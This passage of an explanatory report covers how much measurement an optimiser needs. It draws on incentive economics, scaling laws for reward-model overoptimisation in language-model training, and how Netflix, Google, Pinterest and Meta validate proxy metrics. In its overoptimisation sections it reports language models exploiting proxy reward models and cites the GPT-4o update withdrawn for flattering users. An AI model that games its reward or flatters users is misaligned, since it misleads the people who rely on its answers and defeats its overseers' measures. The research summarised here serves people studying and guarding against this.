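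If measurement consists of n independent survey answers, each costing c, doubling the optimisation strength doubles the best survey budget rather than quadrupling it. The variance V is then s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of one answer, and the sum of the risk cost and the survey cost is lowest at n = bs√(r/2c). The best number of answers is therefore proportional to the strength, b. It does not rise faster because each additional answer reduces the variance by less than the one before.

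*Performance Measurement Technologies and the Trade-off of Risk and Incentives* (Gürtler, 2007) studies a firm that chooses both the strength of its incentives and whether to pay a fixed price to reduce the variance of its performance measure. In one example, a measurement system costs 0.16 and removes three quarters of the variance. When the variance is 1, the system is worth only 0.15, so the firm does not buy it and sets incentive strength at 0.5. When the variance rises to 2.25, the system is worth about 0.166, so the firm buys it and raises incentive strength to 0.64.

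If the variance rises further, to 10, the decision reverses. The same system is then worth about 0.10 by Gürtler's formula, because the firm would use weak incentives with or without it. If a goal is extremely hard to measure, it may be more sensible to weaken the optimiser than to enlarge the survey. The model rules out keeping the optimiser strong without improving the measurement. Gürtler knew of no empirical study of how such investments change the trade-off between risk and incentives, so the evidence for the model is mostly indirect.

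Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, explains why organisations may use strong incentives in uncertain settings. A firm that knows what its workers should do can assign tasks and check that they do them, but when it doesn't know, it delegates the decisions and pays for output. Recommender systems fit this description well. No manager can specify the right next video for each of a billion viewers, which makes an optimiser useful but also makes its choices hard to check.

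More monitoring can also reduce productivity when the agents are people. Zhu (2019) shows that this can happen when new information has strong power to motivate but weak statistical power, because a monitor who holds it privately can abuse it. This is a reason to be careful about judging individual engineers on noisy private data, but it matters little for surveys of viewers.

### From risk to distortion

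The principle does not apply directly to software. A ranking model needs no compensation for uncertain pay, so r is zero and monitoring has no value in the formula. The engineers who tune the model bear some risk, but the operator's main loss comes from distortion.

Distortion still gives a similar rule. In the feed example, suppose each unit of held-back endings raises watch time by d units instead of one. The optimiser then uses bd units of them, at a wasted cost of ½b²d². Reducing d² by one unit saves ½b², so the value of each unit reduction is proportional to the square of the strength, even without risk aversion. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom make the related point that wasteful manipulation of a measure can replace random error and lead to the same best incentives. If the held-back endings also harm viewers in proportion to their use, doubling the strength makes a small reduction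 in distortion between two and four times as valuable.

The budget rule is harder to transfer, because extra survey answers reduce random error but not distortion. To correct the distortion, someone has to identify the action that the proxy overvalues and then change the ranking. The calculation also assumes that costs grow smoothly, which excludes the sudden failures that heavy-tailed errors can cause. The calculation supports increasing monitoring as optimisation strength increases, but the exact factor depends on the system.

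### When random checks deter cheating

Monitoring can also deter bad behaviour. If someone keeps the gain from cheating whether or not they get caught, a check deters them when p × F > G, where p is the probability that the check catches them, F is the penalty and G is the gain. This assumes that they know these values and care only about the average result.

Suppose a misleading campaign earns an advertiser $2,000 more than an honest one, and the platform takes a $10,000 account balance from anyone it catches. To deter misleading campaigns, the platform must catch more than 20% of them. If reviewers recognise only half of the misleading campaigns they inspect, they must inspect more than 40% of all campaigns. If the ad system gets better at finding susceptible viewers and the gain doubles to $4,000, they must inspect more than 80%. If the gain doubled again, even inspecting every campaign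 would not be enough, and the platform would need better reviewers or a larger penalty.

The size of the penalty often matters more than the number of checks. An advertiser who can abandon an account and open another may lose only $500 when caught. If the campaign gains the advertiser $2,000 before the platform detects it, even certain detection would not be a deterrent. The platform would have to block the ad before it ran, or verify advertisers' identities so that a ban costs them more.

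This reasoning applies to advertisers and publishers who adapt to a platform's rules, but the threat of a penalty does not deter an algorithm. If a platform inspects a random 20% of an algorithm's changes and reverses the harmful ones it finds, about 80% of the harmful changes stay in place. The same detection rate could deter almost all rational advertisers if the penalty were large enough. Engineers can add a penalty to the algorithm's training objective, but the check then becomes part of the proxy that the algorithm optimises. The operator therefore needs to check enough changes to find the harmful ones, rather than rely on deterrence, or to limit the damage from those it misses.

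### Why a firm may choose to monitor too little

Real operators rarely bear the whole loss from a bad measure, as the principal has in the models so far. If viewers lose sleep because of a feed or money because of a dishonest ad, most of the loss falls on people outside the company. Suppose the total loss is inversely proportional to the number of survey answers, as in the earlier risk calculation. A company that bears a share q of the loss will then buy √q times the number of answers that would be best for everyone. If it bears 4% of the loss, it buys a fifth of that number, which may be the correct choice from the company's point of view.

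Legal exposure can make the company want to spend even less on monitoring. An internal study showing harm can hurt the company because opponents in a lawsuit may obtain it and argue that the company knew. This is an exception, since information normally can't hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. If the company doesn't expect to fix the problem, it may be better off without the study. A legal duty to measure would weaken the incentive to avoid such studies, and so would rules that treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

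Incentives inside the company can also work against monitoring. In MacKie-Mason's example, programmers paid by the line of code tend to write bloated programs and do little documentation or testing. Goal monitoring can be neglected in the same way, because a manager sees little to reward when a harmful launch is prevented. If the monitoring team reports to the head of the product it measures, the person who sets its budget may lose a bonus because of its findings. Even an independent team can lack the power to act, as with the revenue cap on Meta's enforcement team.

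The main reply is that neglect eventually costs the company money. Viewers leave a feed they regret using, advertisers stop buying ads that don't cause sales, and schools can cancel software that doesn't teach. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of ownership gives this view some support. An agent who owns an asset has a reason to protect its long-term value, and a platform company owns its reputation.

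Their model also shows why the people making decisions may not share the owner's interest. In the model, a firm that owns the asset should give the agent weak incentives for current output, because strong ones lead the agent to neglect the asset. They note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives on sales or profit. A product manager with a large bonus for this quarter's watch time has a strong incentive but doesn't own the asset, and may have changed jobs by the time viewers leave.

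Reputation gives operators the strongest incentive to monitor when the person harmed notices the harm, traces it to the product and can take their money elsewhere. A large advertiser can run a lift test and move its budget. Someone who sleeps badly because of a feed may never blame it, and a pupil usually cannot choose different software. If these incentives set the limit on monitoring, operators will give the most attention to the goals of customers who can measure results and leave.

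## Laboratory measurements of how much goal data optimisation needs

Economic models give reasons to measure more when an optimiser gets stronger, but an operator can't use them to work out how many judgements a particular system needs. The most precise figures come from language-model training, where researchers can set up an artificial goal that a computer can measure as easily as the proxy.

Researchers measure how much goal data optimisation needs by using a "gold" reward model, usually a large one, in place of the people whose preferences matter. The gold model labels the better answer in each of many pairs, and researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. They then optimise a language model against the proxy and score its answers with both reward models along the way. Each label costs very little, so they can repeat the experiment with different amounts of data,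 which would be extremely expensive with human judges.

### How the goal rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% of the pairs for testing.

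They compared two optimisers. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that its answers score better. With both optimisers, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple curves fit the gold score well, where R is the gain over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

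- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and under the second, at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats). It then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats), which they had not used to choose it.

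However, KL divergence in nats is not comparable between the two optimisers. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also took longer to over-optimise. An operator can therefore infer little about a safe KL budget for one optimiser from a safe budget for another.

Once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score.

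Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable language model exploits a proxy's weaknesses sooner. Their models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, but they tested only these two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger models peaked earlier when trained against judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak but began to decline near step 130, while a 4-billion-parameter model peaked near step 320 and smaller ones near the end of the run. Both findings can be true, because the first is measured in nats of KL divergence and the second in training steps. The second matters more to an operator who schedules reviews by date, because upgrading the optimiser may bring the peak forward.

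In the OpenAI experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, limiting how far a system may move from its starting point gives the operator more time to check the goal, but doesn't make a given amount of movement any safer.

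Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With wide budgets, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

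Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to the quality of the summaries, so engineers could not have relied on these usual training statistics for a warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance can start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so waiting for the proxy to level off is no better. A stopping rule therefore needs evidence about the goal, and the optimiser must not have access to that evidence.

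### Two limits on the gain

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M. K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

Their theory starts with a large collection of possible responses. The true value of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. Someone chooses M pairs without knowing the values or which responses the prompt will make relevant, and a judge says which response in each pair is better. The optimiser then picks a relevant response. Its average gain over an uninformed choice is at most

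σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the brackets.

An optimiser that knows nothing about the values gains nothing on average. To do better, it must shift probability towards good responses, and the KL divergence K measures the size of that shift. Very good responses are rare under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so each further improvement requires a larger shift than the last. A standard inequality from information theory implies that, for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Quadrupling the KL budget therefore doubles the upper bound on the gain.

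The other half ignores K and limits what a perfect learner could gain from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and choosing any other response gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. At most about 2pM of the responses the judge saw are relevant to a given prompt, and the optimiser can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected value of the best of that many draws obeys an inequality of the same form, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimising over t again gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The 1 allows for choosing an average response when no relevant one is better.

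Both halves of the finding hold however engineers build the proxy, even when the judge makes random mistakes. The assumption of a bell curve matters more, since heavy tails can completely change the results of strong selection.

### Testing the data limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a language model write 600 responses to each. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the training set by adding prompts with all 300 of their comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of responses.

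For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The gain clearly grows far more slowly than the amount of data. Its exact shape is less certain, because a curve in log M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers made the judge noisy enough to reverse about a third of the labels. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin in tests without noise.

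The experiment mainly supports the part of the law about data. The support for the square root of K comes from the proof and OpenAI's earlier results. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a feed operator can't do without asking more people.

### From nats to judgements

Under the formula, comparisons remain the tighter limit until log(1 + 2pM) reaches K, so the minimum data requirement is M = (e^K − 1)/(2p). The table shows this minimum for p = 0.01, along with the number of best-of-n candidates that corresponds to each KL budget.

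| KL budget K, in nats | Candidates searched | Minimum comparisons | Comparisons for the paper's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 2,700 | 15 million |
| 6 | 1,100 | 20,000 | 810 million |
| 8 | 8,100 | 150,000 | 44 billion |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.1 million | 2.4 trillion |

Each extra nat multiplies the minimum number of comparisons by about 2.7, but it also means searching about 2.7 times as many candidates. For best-of-n, the number of comparisons an operator needs to keep data from becoming the limit is therefore roughly proportional to the number of candidates searched, at about 18 comparisons per candidate when p = 0.01.

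Increasing optimisation from 6 nats to 10 requires 55 times as many comparisons but raises the ceiling on the gain by only 29%. At Kuaishou's response rate, collecting 20,000 answers would take at least 200 million views, and collecting 1.1 million would take at least 11 billion. This conversion from comparisons to views is rough because Kuaishou's respondents rate single videos rather than comparing two.

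The minimum is necessary but may be far from sufficient. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues choose a set of responses in advance and compare every pair in it. Their guarantee matches the KL budget only when p√(2M) is at least about e^K, which is why the numbers in the last column are so large. They describe their upper and lower bounds on the gain as tight because the two differ only by a factor of √2 for large M. But the gain depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, so a small difference in gain can correspond to a huge difference in the number of judgements.

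The true requirement is probably well below the figures in the last column, because comparing every pair is wasteful. At 6 nats, the construction ranks about 40,000 responses. A standard sorting algorithm, which chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, could rank them with roughly 600,000 comparisons if the judge made no mistakes. The theory excludes such algorithms because it assumes the pairs are fixed in advance.

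The value of p, which represents how far a judgement made for one prompt helps with another, is also a guess, since nobody has measured it for a feed. If p were 0.1, the minimum would be a tenth as large. How fast the requirement grows with optimisation is more useful to an operator than any single number in the table.

In the theory, the best possible proxy accounts for its own uncertainty, so optimising past the data limit brings no further gain towards the goal but does no harm. Extra optimisation does damage in practice because real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

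Monitoring requires judgements that engineers keep out of training, but it may require far fewer than optimisation does. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a fall in the share of satisfied answers from 50% to 45% takes about 1,600 answers for each version of a system, regardless of how many candidates the optimiser searched. That is enough to detect a general decline but not a rare failure.

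### Fresh judgements or old ones

An organisation can collect all its judgements before optimisation begins, or spread them out and ask about the optimiser's current output. Spreading them out can help because a proxy is trained on a particular set of answers. As the language model changes, the model produces answers unlike those in the original data, and the proxy has to extrapolate.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited data from the starting model, a reward model can become less accurate as training changes the answers it scores. If the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the old answers is generally not the one that best fits the new ones.

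To correct the reward model without collecting new judgements, they propose retraining it at intervals and giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the language model's current output. They also move the starting point from which the KL penalty is measured. In a summarisation task, the full method raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a separate single run, moving the starting point alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from letting the language model move further, in stages, from where it began.

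Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit of collecting new judgements. If a team covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and retrains the proxy before each stage, the final gold score should be higher by βd log k than with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that the curve's coefficients, α and β, stay constant and that the distances add up.

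Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such stages with a small language model and a gold model of 7 billion parameters, in four rounds that each used new comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Beyond about 200 nats, the model from the first round fell below its starting gold score, while models from the fourth round stayed above it.

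Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results, but it added both newer data and more data, so it doesn't separate their effects. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on the latest round alone. These models had no more comparisons than the first reward model but held up much better under strong optimisation, so it matters when the judgements are made as well as how many there are.

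Timing also matters for the language model. When the researchers continued from a model that had already over-optimised, better reward models often failed to repair it. Restarting from the original model in each round worked best. A feed team that finds a problem may likewise do better to return to an older ranking model, if it has kept one, than to correct the current one.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest measured reduction in the number of judgements needed. It compared several schedules for training a language model with 9 billion parameters. One collected every judgement in advance, one retrained after every 25,600 judgements, and others updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64. All the schedules that used fresh judgements did much better than the one that collected them all in advance.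 The best method needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match the result of 200,000 collected in advance.

Part of this tenfold saving comes from choosing better questions. The best method keeps 100 slightly different versions of the reward model's final layers and requests a judgement on the pair of answers for which their predictions differ most. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at 1 million judgements, where the one-off method would need a billion, but this extends two fitted curves far beyond their data. With frequent updates, earlier online methods collapsed after a while, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

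Another way to use fewer judgements is to skip the easy cases. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses a committee of reward models to vote for the best of 20 answers to each prompt. The committee supplies the label if its members largely agree, and the prompt goes to the judge if they disagree. Across three language models, this took between 18,300 and 31,500 judgements, against 38,400 to 64,000 for a method that sent every prompt to the judge, and it scored higher on a separate test. It used 30% to 40% fewer judgements than the strongest earlier method for similar scores. Sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random worked less well, so the committee's disagreements do identify prompts that are useful to judge.

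This method works well for training a proxy but is risky for monitoring one. If every committee member has learned that longer answers are better, they will all agree, and the method will not consult the judge. An operator who uses it should still send a random sample of questions to people.

### People as judges

Organisations may need more human judgements than these experiments suggest. The gold model and the proxy are both language models and may share biases that people don't have, which would make the gold model unusually easy to imitate. The gold model's score is also the goal by definition, whereas people can approve of something that doesn't serve them. For example, users' approval was an unreliable guide to the quality of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew because the model flattered people.

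The optimisers in these experiments are also simpler than a platform. A recommender team could calculate the KL divergence between last month's ranking and this month's, but the figure would leave out the effects of a new notification schedule or of a publisher who has learned what ranks well. Publishers and advertisers routinely manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of doing so deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

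The most important difference for a feed is that a gold model ranks the same pair of answers the same way throughout an experiment. A viewer who has spent a year on a feed may have different tastes from when they joined, partly because of the feed, so old survey responses can go out of date even if the ranking model stays the same. The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues can't correct for this, because it assumes that people's choices between the same two answers don't change. The operator has to survey these viewers again, and needs a holdout to learn how much of the change the feed caused.

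## How platforms test their own recommendation metrics

Large platforms already have much of what they need to test their metrics, because they try out changes to a feed on random samples of users before releasing them. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine. A team builds a change and tests it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks. If the results look promising, the team takes them to a launch review, where managers decide whether to release the change to everyone.

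Netflix runs thousands of experiments a year, according to *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024). *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) analyses 15 Netflix tests with a median of about 5 million users in each group. The Pinterest home feed tests in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* each used 1.5% of traffic and ran for three to four weeks.

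Reviewers usually base a launch on a decision metric and check that several guardrail metrics have not got worse. Guardrails don't always protect the user. Pinterest's engineers, for example, use immediate engagement, a short-term proxy, as a guardrail. They set the weights in their ranking model to keep it level while improving measures linked to retention.

A holdout measures the combined effect of many launches. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran one on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, keeping one group on an unchanged recommender while the other received every update. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix periodically repeats such tests on a small fraction of its members. Zito and colleagues say the best tool they have found for validating a proxy is a long-term holdout that covers every launch based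 on it.

### How small an effect a test can detect

For a test with two equal groups, the standard rule for the number of users in each group is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measurement between users and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ.

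To detect a change that raises satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, a platform needs 160,000 users in each group if it can log the outcome for everyone, or 16 million if it knows the outcome only from a survey that 1% of users answer. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many users in either case.

With 5 million users in each group, Netflix could detect an effect as small as about 0.0018 standard deviations on a metric it logs for every user. On a survey with a 1% response rate, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.018 standard deviations. A team that monitors its goals with such a survey can therefore tune a feed using effects ten times smaller than the survey can detect.

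Guardrail metrics miss small harms for the same reason. A change that lowers a fully logged guardrail metric by 0.005 standard deviations has about a 29% chance of triggering an alarm in a test with 160,000 users per group. If 20 such changes launch and their effects add up, they lower the metric by 0.1 standard deviations in total.

A holdout helps most when many launches each do a small harm. Detecting one of 20 equal harms with a survey would take 640,000 answers per group, or 64 million users at a 1% response rate. Detecting all 20 together takes only 1,600 answers per group, or 160,000 users, because the combined effect is 20 times as large and the required sample falls with the square of the effect. However, the operator doesn't learn which launch did the damage, and if the changes were good, the holdout group has gone without them.

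These figures can also be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If a change drives unhappy viewers away, average satisfaction can rise because those viewers no longer answer.

### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

Surrogate metrics are meant to shorten the wait for a slow outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several quick measurements into one prediction of that outcome. The analyst first fits a model that predicts the slow outcome from the quick measurements, using past records that contain both. In a new experiment, the analyst runs each person's quick measurements through the model and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

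Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term ones, on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of a direct estimate. The index can be more precise because its predictions leave out much of the random variation of later years.

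The method assumes that the experiment assigned people at random, which a platform can ensure. It also needs two less certain assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out formally. *Surrogacy* means that once the analyst knows a person's quick measurements and background, knowing the person's group gives no further information about the slow outcome. *Comparability* means that the relationship between the quick measurements and the slow outcome is the same in the past records as in the new experiment.

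Autoplay is an example of how surrogacy can fail. Suppose that, in past data, an extra hour of viewing a week goes with a two-point rise in the percentage of people who still subscribe a year later. If autoplay adds half an hour a week, the index predicts a gain of one point. But if autoplay also irritates people in a way that viewing time does not capture, and this lowers that percentage by 1.5 points, the true effect is a loss of half a point.

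Surrogacy can fail even when a change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measurements. People with more free time may watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer, so a model fitted to past data will attribute some of the effect of free time to viewing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes make surrogates overestimate long-term effects. In some cases short-term engagement rises overall while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

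*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions require a relationship to be the same, either in the treated and untreated groups or in old and new data. Strong optimisation can make either assumption false. A change designed to raise viewing time may break the link between viewing and satisfaction, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. A feed that differs greatly from the one in the records may be outside the range where the link held, as in the extremal form.

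For modest changes, there is fairly good evidence that early results predict later ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test groups at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict the effect on the same outcome at day 63, and the statistical conclusions from the predictions matched those from the actual results about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that deserved a launch based on the 63-day results.

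Both results can be true because many changes have no detectable effect at either date. If 10% of changes were worth launching and the index missed 30% of those but made no other mistakes, it would still match the later result for 97% of changes.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from industry, lists situations where measuring the same outcome early works less well. A two-week test has no obvious equivalent of monthly active users, and events such as travel bookings may be too rare for such a short test. Practitioners also warned about new products and radical changes to existing ones, where comparability is least plausible.

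### Learning from past experiments whether a proxy works

A company with hundreds of old experiments can check whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the slow outcome. Simply plotting one estimated effect against the other can be badly misleading, because heavy users click more and are also more likely to stay. If a few extra heavy users land in the treatment group by chance, both estimates rise even when the change did nothing.

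Bibaut and colleagues correct for this by measuring how the two outcomes vary together among ordinary users, calculating how much shared noise this creates in a test of a given size, and subtracting it. Suppose the true effects on clicks and purchases have a covariance of −1, because clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. If shared noise adds 3 in tests with a million users, the observed covariance is +2 and clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. With 15 million users, the noise adds only 0.2 and the observed covariance is −0.8, which has the right sign.

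Real Netflix data show a milder version of the problem. Across 96 comparisons, the slope between short-term and long-term effects was about 50% steeper when the researchers cut each test to 1 million users than when they used 15 million. Subtracting the noise typically removed about 63% of the bias, although the researchers measured the bias against their own corrected estimate from the full data.

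A good proxy must also be sensitive enough to move in a short test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in a single number, the correlation between the proxy effect that a test will observe and the true long-term effect:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. For example, a closely related but noisy metric with ρ = 0.8 and a variance ratio of 3 has a quality of 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.45 of a cruder metric with ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25. In a test ten times as large, both ratios fall by a factor of ten, and the closely related metric has the higher quality, at 0.70 compared with 0.49.

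Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated these quantities from 307 experiments on a large recommender system, using a statistical model that separates true effects from noise. On experiments not used for fitting, their weighted mix of three metrics had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. By the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.30 means the observed proxy effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign only about 60% of the time. That figure includes many changes with effects close to zero, and companies act mainly on clear results, but errors could still be common.

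Zito and colleagues at Google searched for proxies with the best trade-offs between sensitivity and correlation with the long-term outcome. Across 70 candidate metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to be less closely related to that outcome. They fitted a proxy to 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 later ones. The proxy moved detectably 8.5 times as often as the short-term reading of the outcome. It detected 72% of significant changes in the long-term outcome, compared with 40% for the short-term reading.

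The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome in those experiments, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses. This is reassuring, but a disagreement counts only if both measurements move significantly. The short-term reading was significant in at most 12% of the experiments, since 8.5 times its share can't exceed 100%. When a goal is hard to measure, a low count of detected disagreements is weak evidence that disagreements are rare.

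All of these methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones, which is why Google refits its proxy every five or six months. YouTube's engineers report that their software agents run about a hundred experiments a week. At that rate, a team would run more than 2,000 experiments between refits, so a schedule that suited manual experiments may be too slow for automated ones.

Chou shows that larger tests can worsen decisions based on a bad proxy. Noise hides many of the proxy's irrelevant movements in a small test, but they become statistically significant in a large one. With the settings Chou simulates for a correlation of 0.8, a change with no effect on the outcome would pass a proxy-only test about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and about 45% of the time with 20,000, instead of the intended 5%.

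Chou proposes blending the proxy with the outcome and giving the outcome more weight in larger tests. At Netflix, about 60% of test groups showed a significant change in clicks, and about 25% showed one in plays, which the company values more. The best blend used only clicks when groups had fewer than about 2 million users, gave clicks and plays roughly equal weight at 5 million, and put about 90% of the weight on plays at 25 million. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates that a new launch rule would have raised the total gains from a sample of past Netflix experiments by about 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

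### What counts as the long term

These methods compare a quick metric with a slower one, usually a measure of continued use. Pinterest's researchers, for example, counted users as having returned if they were active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks and then on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of low-activity users met this standard.

The main measure in Pinterest's live tests was the "successful session", a visit with at least one action such as a save, a search or a closeup (opening a Pin to see it in more detail). Rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions raised successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%, but neither figure measures whether people found what they wanted.

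An operator can catch a mistake even with a measure of continued use if it waits long enough and looks at groups of users separately. Pinterest added a penalty for recommendations that people opened and left within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but measuring for longer showed worse retention and engagement among less active users, which an average taken after two weeks might well have hidden. The team shortened their threshold to half a second, and in a month-long test the revised penalty raised successful sessions by 0.16%, with positive trends in both groups.

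In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) try to predict engagement with a new version of a conversational assistant at Meta before any user sees it. A classifier scores the new version's replies in 4,832 fixed conversations, estimating how likely users would be to return within six hours. A second model uses these scores and other information about the new version to predict engagement over seven days.

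The researchers finalised this method and then tested it on eight later experiments with 113 comparisons. The full method predicted 75 effects, of which 58 were significant in the predicted direction and none in the opposite direction. The classifier alone predicted 72, of which 24 were significant in the predicted direction and 31 in the opposite direction. Most of the improvement came from a term for whether the new model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When both models were in the same tier, the full method's advantage over the classifier alone was too small to establish.

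The errors may have occurred because the classifier was trained on conversations with existing assistants and was inaccurate on replies from very different models. If so, its results would not be comparable across models, and a platform would discover this only by continuing to run live experiments.

| Company | Quick measurement | Slower outcome it should predict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | First 14 days of an outcome | The same outcome at day 63 | Zhang and colleagues |
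| Netflix | Clicks | Plays | Chou |
| Google | A weighted mix of usage metrics | Daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test | Zito and colleagues |
| Pinterest | Saves and deep exploration | Regular activity over the next two weeks | *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* |
| Meta | Predicted return within six hours | Engagement over seven days | Li and colleagues |

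None of the slower outcomes in the table records whether people themselves thought the time was well spent. Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare" and point out that someone may return within six hours because the assistant helped, or because it didn't and the problem remains. They therefore recommend the method only for choosing which versions to test, and leave launch decisions to live experiments and human review.

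Retention is better evidence of viewer satisfaction than clicks are, because people who dislike a service enough tend to leave. But people may also stay out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention is also a proxy.

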